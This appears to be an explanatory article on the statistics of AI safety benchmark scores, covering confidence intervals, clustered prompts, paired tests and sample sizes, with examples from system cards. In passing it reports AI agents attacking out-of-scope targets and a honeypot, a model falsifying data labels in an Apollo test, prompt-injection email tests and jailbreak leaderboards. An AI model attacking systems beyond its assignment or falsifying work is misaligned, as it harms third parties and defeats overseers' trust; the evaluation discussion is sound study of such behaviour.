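# How to tell whether an AI system's safety-benchmark gains are real, overall and for subgroups

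## What is a safety score, and why can it change when the model does not?

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts that AI developers and outside evaluators use to measure how often a model behaves unacceptably. The models are mostly large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that write text and increasingly take actions in response to requests. Some prompts ask outright for something harmful, while others are ambiguous or come from a user who seems to be in distress. The evaluator runs the model on every prompt, grades each response and reports the share that passed, called the safety score. The share that failed is the failure rate. Developers publish these scores in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their capability and safety tests. When a developer claims that a new model is safer than the last one, the evidence is usually a comparison of the two models' scores.

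A safety score is a measurement, and two measurements of an unchanged model will generally differ. On a test of a few hundred prompts, the difference can be larger than the gains developers announce.

### From prompt to score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update of the models behind ChatGPT, shows how a safety score is produced. OpenAI starts with conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use, sorted into categories such as self-harm, extremism and hate. In one conversation, for example, a user might hint at self-harm, and the model writes a reply. OpenAI runs the model without the live product's extra filters and at the lowest reasoning effort, because most usage is at that setting. A judge (an automatic grader, usually another language model) then labels the reply 1 if OpenAI's policy allows it and 0 if the policy forbids it. The score is the average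 of these labels.

The score goes by different names. OpenAI used "not_unsafe" in August. A month later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. Tests of resistance to deliberate attack often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of adversarial attempts that get a response judged harmful, so lower is better. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Scores from different system cards are therefore not directly comparable, even if they have the same name.

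An evaluator can report one number for the whole test, an aggregate, or a separate number for each subgroup, such as a category of harm, a language or a group of people. An invented test of 300 prompts might come out like this:

| Category (invented figures) | Prompts | Failures | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 150 | 4 | 97.3% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 2 | 98.0% |
| Hate | 50 | 3 | 94.0% |
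| All prompts | 300 | 9 | 97.0% |

One more failure in the hate category would lower that category's score by two points and the aggregate by a third of a point. Real categories can be about this small. OpenAI's August table doesn't give prompt counts, but its six models have only three different extremism scores, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match three, four and five failures in 53 prompts. A larger set could round to the same scores. If there were 53 prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, scored 0.906 rather than the previous ChatGPT model's 0.943 because it had two more failures.

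### The prompts on the test and the prompts it stands for

A test of 300 prompts is useful mainly as a sample for estimating the failure rate on all prompts of that kind, including ones that users will write next month. Miller (2024) formalizes this view in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions on a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper for a wider audience, calls this population a "question universe".

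*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the broader set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out. A claim that a model "is safer" is nearly always about performance on the broader set of questions.

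The population is partly a convenient fiction. Test builders rarely draw prompts at random from a larger set, and Miller describes the population as hypothetical. It also may not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI built its August benchmark around cases that its models did not yet handle well, and says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score of 97% on such a test estimates how the model performs on the kind of hard cases the builder looked for. It does not mean that three in a hundred ordinary conversations go wrong.

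Several things can move a score while the model stays the same:

- The choice of prompts matters, since another 300 of the same kind would include more or fewer of those that the model gets wrong.
- Responses vary, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.
- Judges make mistakes: OpenAI traced some of the apparent errors in one test of its GPT-5.2 model to "grader issues".
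- Test settings such as reasoning effort change the behaviour under test, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware to the list, since the same calculation can come out slightly differently from one run to another.

A model's responses to the same prompt can vary more than one might expect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each. The runs differed in random seed (the starting number for the model's chance choices) and temperature (the setting for how much chance enters). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part, it changed on 5 to 12%, which Larsen attributes to hardware effects and the judge. An overall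 score varies less than these percentages suggest, because prompts that change to unsafe partly cancel those that change to safe. The models were also fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports how much the overall score varies between runs of SimpleAudit, a tool that rates a model's safety from 0 to 100. For safe models, the score from a single run differed from the score over ten runs by 8.3 points on average. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points, but a small difference is expected because the nine runs were taken from the same ten.

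### An unchanged model, tested twice

An invented example puts a size on the problem. Suppose that a model fails on exactly 3% of all prompts of some kind. An evaluator draws 300 of them at random, runs each once, and has a judge that never errs. The expected number of failures is 300 × 0.03 = 9. The actual number varies around 9 with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of

√(300 × 0.03 × 0.97) = √8.73 ≈ 2.95,

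or about 3. Roughly three tests in four will produce between 6 and 12 failures, which means scores between 98% and 96%.

Suppose the evaluator tests the same model again on 300 fresh prompts. Both results vary, and their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up: 8.73 + 8.73 = 17.46. The difference between the two failure counts therefore has a standard deviation of √17.46 ≈ 4.18 failures, or 1.39 percentage points. A two-point difference is six failures. Because failures come in whole numbers, "six or more" begins at 5.5 on the bell curve that approximates the difference, which is 5.5 / 4.18 ≈ 1.32 standard deviations from zero. So two tests of the same model will differ by at least two points, in one direction or the other, about 19% of the time. Half of those differences look like gains, so an unchanged model has nearly a one in ten chance of appearing at least two points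 safer on the second test.

This result depends on drawing fresh prompts for each run. If the model always fails on the same 3% of prompts and never on the others, a second run on the same 300 gives the same score, because all the noise comes from which prompts are drawn. If it instead fails on each prompt in 3% of attempts, reusing the prompts removes none of the noise. Real models lie somewhere between, and Miller splits a score's variance into the part due to the choice of prompts and the part due to randomness in the answers.

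The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited testing of the same kind would give. In the example, it is 2.95 / 300, or 0.98 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured score, so a test with nine failures gives 97% ± 1.9 percentage points, or 95.1% to 98.9%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true value. However, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this simple formula is unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts.

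To compare two scores, evaluators start from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that nothing really changed. The *p-value* is the chance, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one they saw. For the two-point difference, it is 0.19, the 19% just computed. Evaluators call a difference *statistically significant* when its p-value is below a threshold they set beforehand, by custom 0.05. In the example, that takes nine failures, a difference of three points, which has a p-value of about 0.04.

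*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 3% with the old model to 1% with the new one. With 300 fresh prompts for each model, an ordinary significance test would detect the improvement about four times in ten.

### Two common misreadings

A p-value of 0.05 means that noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 5% of the time. People often read it as a 5% chance that the gain is false, but that chance also depends on how common real gains are. Imagine 100 model updates, of which 90 change nothing and 10 cut the failure rate from 3% to 1%. (These figures are also invented.) At the 0.05 threshold, about 4.5 of the 90 unchanged models will show a significant difference, and half of those, about 2.25, will look like gains. The tests will detect about 4 of the 10 real improvements. More than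 a third of the roughly six significant gains will therefore be false.

The other mistake is to read "not significant" as "nothing changed". In the example, a model that had eliminated two thirds of its failures would still get a non-significant result more than half the time. The wording of system cards encourages this mistake. OpenAI writes in the August card that the new model performs "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the old one in most categories. It uses similar words about its tests for users under 18, where the score for prompts about eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808 and the score for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities rose from 0.725 to 0.865. Gains of 17 and 14 points are far too large to call "comparable" in the everyday sense. In a plain comparison of two pass rates at the 0.05 threshold, a 17-point gap between scores like these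 would miss significance only with about 50 prompts or fewer. Either the test was about that small or OpenAI applied a stricter standard, and in both cases the result is inconclusive.

### Noise, size and meaning

A statistically significant result shows, at most, that a difference is larger than noise. It doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, and testing more prompts doesn't change that. With a million prompts for each model, a fall in the failure rate from 3.0% to 2.9% would pass any usual significance threshold, and it would mean one fewer failure per thousand hard cases. That reduction could matter a lot if the failures are serious and the requests frequent, but very little otherwise.

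A safety test also may not measure safety at all. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that supports. In one of her examples, spotting errors planted in published biology lab protocols does not show that a model can help someone rescue a failed experiment, though the two skills may overlap. Adding more prompts to an evaluation does not close the gap between what it measures and what people claim it shows.

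OpenAI found such a gap in August. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, with a program playing a difficult user, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the previous model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop OpenAI reported as statistically significant. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses on the subject in its online experiments, and said it would investigate the disparity. Noise probably doesn't explain the drop in the simulation. The simulated users may differ from real ones in a way that affects the model's replies, or the online experiments may have been too coarse to detect the change.

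## How uncertain is a single score, and what does a score of no failures show?

For nine failures in 300 prompts, the simplest formula gave a safety score of 97% with a 95% interval of 95.1% to 98.9%. If p is the share of prompts that passed and n is the number of prompts, the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The formula assumes that measured scores form a bell curve around the true score. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption for averages of many independent results. Far more results are needed when the true score is near 0% or 100% than when it is near 50%, and safety scores are mostly near 100%.

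### Where the usual formula fails

With one failure in 50 prompts, the formula gives 98% ± 3.9 points, so the interval extends to an impossible 101.9%. With no failures, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width, even though 50 clean responses don't prove that the model never fails.

A less visible but more harmful fault is that the formula estimates the error from the measured score, so a lucky result produces both a better score and a narrower interval. If a model's true failure rate is 3% and it is tested on 100 prompts, it has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, which gives an interval of zero width at a 0% failure rate. It has a 14.7% chance of failing exactly once, which gives an interval that ends at 2.95%, just below the true rate. In another 0.3% of cases, nine or more failures put the whole interval above 3%. The "95%" interval therefore misses the true value about 20%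 of the time, nearly always by making the model look safer than it is. With 300 prompts, about 94% of intervals contain the true value, but misses that make the model look safer still outnumber the others by about five to one.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by working backwards. It takes each possible true rate, computes the standard error that the test would have if that rate were correct, and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured score. For nine failures in 300, consider a true failure rate of 5.6%. The standard error would be √(0.056 × 0.944/300), or 1.33 points, and 1.96 times that is 2.6 points. The measured 3.0% lies 2.6 points below 5.6%, so 5.6% is the upper limit. Solving for both limits at once, with z = 1.96, gives

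(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which is 94.4% to 98.4% safe. This interval is about as wide as the simple one but sits lower.

The exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, does not use the bell curve at all. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of nine or fewer failures in 300 is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of nine or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it is wider than necessary.

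A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a description of what the evaluator believed before the test. Evaluators often use a Beta distribution because updating it only takes addition. Beta(1, 1) gives every failure rate from 0 to 100% the same weight. After nine failures and 291 passes, it becomes Beta(1 + 9, 1 + 291), and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true failure rate lies inside this interval, which is what people tend to think a confidence interval means. However, an evaluator with a different prior would get a different interval from the same test.

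| Method | 9 failures in 300 | 1 failure in 50 | 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 95.1–98.9% | 94.1–101.9% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 94.4–98.4% | 89.5–99.6% | 98.7–100% |
| Exact | 94.4–98.6% | 89.4–99.9% | 98.8–100% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) | 94.4–98.4% | 89.6–99.5% | 98.8–99.99% |

Safety tests often have categories of about 50 prompts. With one failure in 50, the simple formula puts the lower limit for the score more than four percentage points too high.

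### How small is too small?

Much of the current discussion of error bars starts from Miller's 2024 framework. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, the central limit theorem gives a simple formula for the standard error of a score. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that scores need error bars but object to this way of computing them. They worry that benchmarks are getting smaller. Expert-written tests are expensive (one set of 510 labelled contracts cost around $2 million), and even a large benchmark often breaks down into small subtasks. To test the formula, they simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 simulated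 evaluations in total. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

On tests of 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much the score moves, also did poorly on small tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time at every test size.

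The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates, including those near 50%, where the simple formula works well, so it understates the problem when failures are rare. For the model that fails 3% of the time, the shortfall at 100 prompts was 15 points. The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests, since Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions and decline to name a cut-off. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to use the simple formula for a safety score.

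### Prompts that come in families

All four intervals assume that the results are independent. Test builders, however, often write 30 scenarios and vary each one ten ways, for example by changing the wording or the user's age. Variants of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

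where m is the number of prompts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. If ρ is 0, the variants are unrelated. If it is 1, they always give the same result. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 prompts then carry as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent ones. Nine failures would give a Wilson interval of roughly 88.5% to 99.3%.

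Evaluators can estimate the loss from the results. Miller's *clustered standard error* is calculated using every pair of questions in the same group, and it is larger than the ordinary standard error if the two tend to score above or below average together. He computed it for Anthropic's models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, which imply correlations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore high but realistic. The correlation may be different for safety scenarios, so a safety tester would need to measure it.

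In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups produced intervals of the right width at every sample size.

### Many responses to one prompt

Repeated responses to the same prompt are the extreme case of a family of related prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs each of the 300 prompts 20 times and treats the 6,000 responses as if they came from 6,000 different prompts. At a 3% failure rate, the simple formula gives a margin of error of ± 0.43 points instead of ± 1.9. But if the model fails all 20 times on the same nine prompts and never on the others, the repeats add no information about how it would do on prompts outside the test, and the correct margin is still ± 1.9 points.

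Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt first, then computing the standard error from the 300 averages. Repeats still help, but they reduce only the noise from the model's random choice of words. In his example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two responses per question cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of responses cuts it by more than two thirds.

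The mistake can greatly understate uncertainty. In *Benchmaxxing Series*, the pseudonymous blogger cstorm125 (2026) simulated models answering 4,000 questions eight times each. Resampling the questions gave an interval of about ±1.6 points, while resampling the repeated answers gave ±0.8. Dividing again, without justification, by the square root of the number of resamples gave ±0.12. With intervals that narrow, two identical models appeared significantly different about 40% of the time. The blogger hints at having seen this in published work but names nobody, so the simulation doesn't show how common the mistake is.

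### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose that a model passes every one of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials, this is 0.99%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The table above gives slightly higher limits because two-sided intervals leave 2.5% on each side.)

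Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 29,956 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra reports no failures on several tests, but some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. They include results from tests of Astra inside "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, and from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

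| Test with no failures | Trials | Upper bound if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting a permission that changed during a task | 17 | 16.2% |
| Resisting misleading hints | 151 | 2.0% |
| Apollo's control runs in a data-labelling task | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flags of the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 | 0.0055% |

OpenAI reports the result for misleading hints as 0.00%, which is more precise than 151 tasks can support. Only the simulated coding work is large enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and only if the automatic monitor would have recognized such behaviour.

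The number of trials can also overstate the evidence when the trials are not independent. In another test of dots, OpenAI sent the agent 16,600 malicious emails and recorded no successful attacks. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02%. However, the emails arrived in only 100 runs of 166 emails each, and an agent that becomes suspicious of one email may treat the rest of the batch differently. If the outcomes within a run had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 165 × 0.1 = 17.5. The 16,600 emails would then count as about 950 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 0.3%. If each run counts as a single trial, the bound is 3%.

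### Astra and the honeypot

The most prominent zero in the Astra card comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The company took the hardest problems from the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym and planted a *honeypot*, a tempting target outside the assignment, in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, even after failing repeatedly at the assigned problem. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

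Sol's figure depends on the version and settings of the test. It was 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's figure was zero every time.

OpenAI's written results don't give the number of runs, but the percentages imply a minimum. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of cases at maximum effort, which requires at least 75 runs, because one success in 74 would round to 1.4%. Other percentages imply more runs. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the honeypot test, which requires about 400 runs, though these may include several effort settings. In the updated version, Sol solved 0.3% of its problems, which requires at least 286 runs.

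If the runs were independent, 75 clean ones would put Astra's attack rate below 3.9%, and 400 would put it below 0.75%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference from Sol in either case. It is less clear how close to zero Astra's true rate is, and for what range of situations.

The runs were probably not independent in the way that matters most. OpenAI notes that the test used only two planted services, during unusually difficult problems, so it offers limited evidence about other tasks. Four hundred runs may show how Astra treats those two services. But as a sample of all the systems an agent might attack, they are closer to two trials than to 400, and the upper bound on the failure rate after two trials with no failures is 78%.

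A score of no failures also depends on how every run is labelled. When OpenAI repeated the honeypot test with different time budgets, its grader flagged one attempt by Astra, but staff reviewed it and called it a false positive. In a test of 300 runs, one such decision lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.6% to 1.0%.

### The bound covers only what the evaluator sampled

An upper bound applies only to trials like those in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra a different set of simulated cybersecurity problems, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, with a Wilson interval of 9.5% to 15.2%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These results, which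 OpenAI includes in its card, are consistent with the honeypot result because the honeypot bound doesn't cover these situations. AISI adds that Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behaviour outside a simulation remains uncertain.

Apollo's test is an even clearer example because only the prompt changed. The 20,000 control runs, which produced no false labels, used prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%, which is about eleven times the upper bound from the control runs.

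The limit is most serious when the trials are attacks, since attackers choose their methods. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, launched a leaderboard of how well models withstand attempts to bypass their safeguards. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

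The formula applies almost directly to the 1,000 random attacks, because software drew them at random from a defined collection. Fewer than 0.3% of such attacks should be universal jailbreaks for those two models. The same arithmetic gives 0.6% for the 500 expert-guided attacks, but that number means little because experts don't choose attacks at random, and another team with more time might try things this one did not.

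In FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks (about 1.8% of attempts), while expert guidance found 231 (about 46%). The rate from random search was a poor guide to the rate with expert guidance. FAR.AI cautions that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure, and it left the more complex attacks out of this version of its standard.

FAR.AI also converts its zero successes into a cost, estimating that finding a universal jailbreak for the two resistant models would cost more than $14,200. If $14,200 was the cost of all 1,500 attempts on a model, the results support a minimum of only about $4,700. Zero successes in 1,500 attempts rule out success rates above about 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. At that rate, a success would take 500 attempts on average, a third of the number FAR.AI made.

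### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A deployed model may receive millions of requests a day, and no evaluator can test that many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolating from a smaller test. The method replaces the yes-or-no result for each prompt with the probability that the prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, called the *elicitation probability*. A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single trial, as will one that does so once in a billion, but their elicitation probabilities distinguish them.

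The forecast depends on the prompts in the sample with the highest elicitation probabilities. The maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits that rise with extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If the highest probability among 1,000 prompts were 0.1% and tripled with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it would be 0.1% × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7% among a million prompts. Results from a test with no observed failures could therefore still help predict failures after release.

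The extrapolation needs stronger assumptions than the rule of three. The pattern among the worst prompts in the test has to continue among much rarer ones, and future requests have to resemble those in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* leaves to later work both uncertainty estimates and checks on whether the sample reaches far enough into the tail. It also suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, where the forecasts can be revised as real requests arrive. Without uncertainty estimates, a forecast is better used as a reason to investigate than as proof that a failure will stay rare.

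### If the prompts are not a random sample

Apart from FAR.AI's random search, almost none of these tests used randomly drawn trials, and Miller's larger population is hypothetical. A critic can fairly ask what a confidence interval describes if the population does not exist.

A developer can limit the claim to benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these prompts. The interval then reflects only the randomness in the model's outputs, and the developer doesn't have to assume the prompts were sampled from a hypothetical larger population. That may be enough for a regression check on a fixed list of known problems.

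Most safety claims go further, and for them the interval is best treated as the minimum uncertainty. It shows how much the score would vary if the same builders wrote another set of prompts using the same methods. Differences between their prompts and the situations that matter add further error, which a larger test doesn't reduce. In an invented example, the builders' method covers four fifths of the relevant situations, where the model fails 3% of the time, and misses the remaining fifth, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%. As the builders add prompts, the interval narrows around 3%. With 300 prompts, the Wilson interval around a measured 3% still contains 4.4%. With 10,000, it runs from about 2.7% to 3.4% and excludes the true overall rate.

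The objection therefore matters most for large tests with narrow intervals. A wide interval leaves a claim of safety unsupported whether or not the prompts are a random sample, but relying on a narrow one requires a separate argument that the prompts represent the situations in question. That argument is easier to make when there is a real set of cases for the prompts to represent. For its simulated coding work, OpenAI used its own staff's past tasks, though it still warns that the results are a weaker guide to how outside customers will use the model.

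## How is a gain over the previous model tested, and how many prompts does it take?

Suppose a developer runs the same 500 prompts on two models. The old model fails 20 and the new one fails 10, so the safety score rises from 96% to 98%. The Wilson intervals are 93.9% to 97.4% for the old model and 96.4% to 98.9% for the new one. Because these intervals overlap by one percentage point, many readers would conclude that the data can't distinguish the models.

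The difference between two scores can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap. For the intervals to separate by chance, the old model would have to be unlucky and the new one lucky at the same time, each by nearly two standard errors, which is much rarer than either alone. If both scores have the same standard error, simple 95% intervals separate when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only √2 times that of one score, so the difference becomes significant when the scores are 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart. Between 2.77 and 3.92, the intervals overlap but the difference is significant. For example, if the new model had failed 8 prompts instead of 10, its interval would still overlap with the old model's, but the p-value would be about 0.02.

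Intervals that don't overlap do show a significant difference. When they overlap, the evaluator has to test the difference itself.

### The unpaired test

The unpaired test treats the two results as separate samples. If nothing changed, the best estimate of the common failure rate is 30 failures in 1,000 responses, or 3%. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 1.08 percentage points.

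The measured difference of 2 points is 1.85 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.06. The gain is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

This test needs only the two scores and the number of prompts, so an outsider can run it on published results, even if the two models were tested on different prompts. When both were tested on the same prompts, it leaves out useful information about how they compare on each prompt.

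### The paired test

A paired comparison looks at each prompt separately. Prompts that both models pass, or both fail, don't help to show which model is safer. Only the disagreements do. In the example, the number of disagreements depends on how many prompts defeat both models:

| Outcome on 500 shared prompts (invented figures) | 8 prompts defeat both | None defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 8 | 0 |
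| Only the old model fails | 12 | 20 |
| Only the new model fails | 2 | 10 |
| Both pass | 478 | 470 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.013 | 0.099 |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.1 to 4.1 |

The exact McNemar test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, because if nothing changed, either model is equally likely to be the one that failed. The middle column has 14 disagreements, and the new model failed in only two of them. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384, or 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.013.

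The intervals in the last row use Miller's paired standard error. He subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error of the average. If d is the share of prompts on which the models disagree and δ is the difference between their scores, this is approximately

√((d − δ²)/n).

With 14 disagreements, the standard error of the paired difference is √((0.028 − 0.0004)/500), or 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for the unpaired test. Using this formula to test the gain gives a p-value of 0.007, but that relies on a bell-curve approximation. The exact test is safer with so few disagreements.

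Pairing helps because both models tend to fail on the same hard prompts. If their failures were unrelated, they would share 500 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.4 failures on average, so the last column is close to what two unrelated models would produce. Pairing doesn't help there, and the p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.10 because the exact test is slightly more conservative than the unpaired one. Successive versions of a model usually have much in common, so the middle column is probably more realistic.

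The difference between the same two published scores can therefore be significant or not, depending on results that developers seldom release. Miller recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation in the middle column is 0.55, and a reader who knows it can calculate the paired standard error without seeing the models' responses.

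### How many prompts does it take?

The sample-size formula follows from two requirements. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The measured difference also varies around the true one, and it has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. For 80% power, that point must be at the significance threshold, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the old model's failure rate is p₁ and the new one's is p₂, then

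p₁ − p₂ = 2.80 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 4% to 2%, n is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts for each model. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* uses a slightly more complex formula that gives nearly the same answer. In one of its examples, distinguishing 85% accuracy from 87% takes 4,724 questions, and 80.2% of 40,000 simulated tests of that size detected the difference.

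For a paired test, the number of disagreements replaces the two failure rates. When the gain is small, Sabr Research's paired formula reduces to roughly

n = 7.85 × d/δ².

The paired column below assumes that the old model also fails on 80% of the prompts the new model fails on, as in the example of eight shared failures.

| True fall in the failure rate | Unpaired test, prompts per model | Paired test, shared prompts |
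|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 220 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 | 550 |
| 3% to 1% | 770 | 470 |
| 3% to 2% | 3,820 | 1,410 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,320 | 1,100 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 2,200 |

These numbers are approximate, and an exact test needs somewhat more prompts. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator should also multiply the number by the design effect.

The safer the previous model already is, the more prompts it takes to demonstrate the same proportional gain. In the table, showing that a failure rate has halved from 10% to 5% takes 430 prompts per model, and showing that a rate of 1% has halved takes eleven times as many. A test large enough for one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

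### When repeated responses help

Running each prompt several times is often cheaper than writing new prompts. Miller's sample-size formula separates the part of the noise that repeats can reduce from the part they can't:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² measures how much the models' true difference varies from prompt to prompt. The two σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's responses to a given prompt, and the K terms are the numbers of responses per prompt.

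In an invented example, the old model fails half the time on 8% of prompts and never on the others. The new model fails half the time on 4%, all of them among the old model's 8%. Their overall failure rates are therefore 4% and 2%. The randomness terms are 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 for the old model and 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for the new one, and ω² is 0.0096. The test takes about 780 prompts with one response per prompt and about 310 with five. Adding more responses per prompt cannot reduce the number of prompts below about 190.

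Total responses still rise from 780 to about 1,530 per model, so repeats make sense when prompts are hard to write and responses are easy to collect.

### The smallest change a test can detect

Often the test already exists and the number of prompts is fixed. The evaluator can then solve instead for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true change the test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, this is 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

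When both models answer the same 500 prompts and their results differ on 2.8% of them, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.1 points. When each model gets its own 500 prompts and the old model's failure rate is 3%, the new model's rate would have to reach about 6.8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The test would miss a doubling to 6% more than a third of the time.

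Capability benchmarks have the same problem. Sabr Research calculates that an unpaired comparison on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, can't reliably detect differences below 15.2 points between models that solve about half the problems. In Miller's paired example with 198 questions, using ten responses per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

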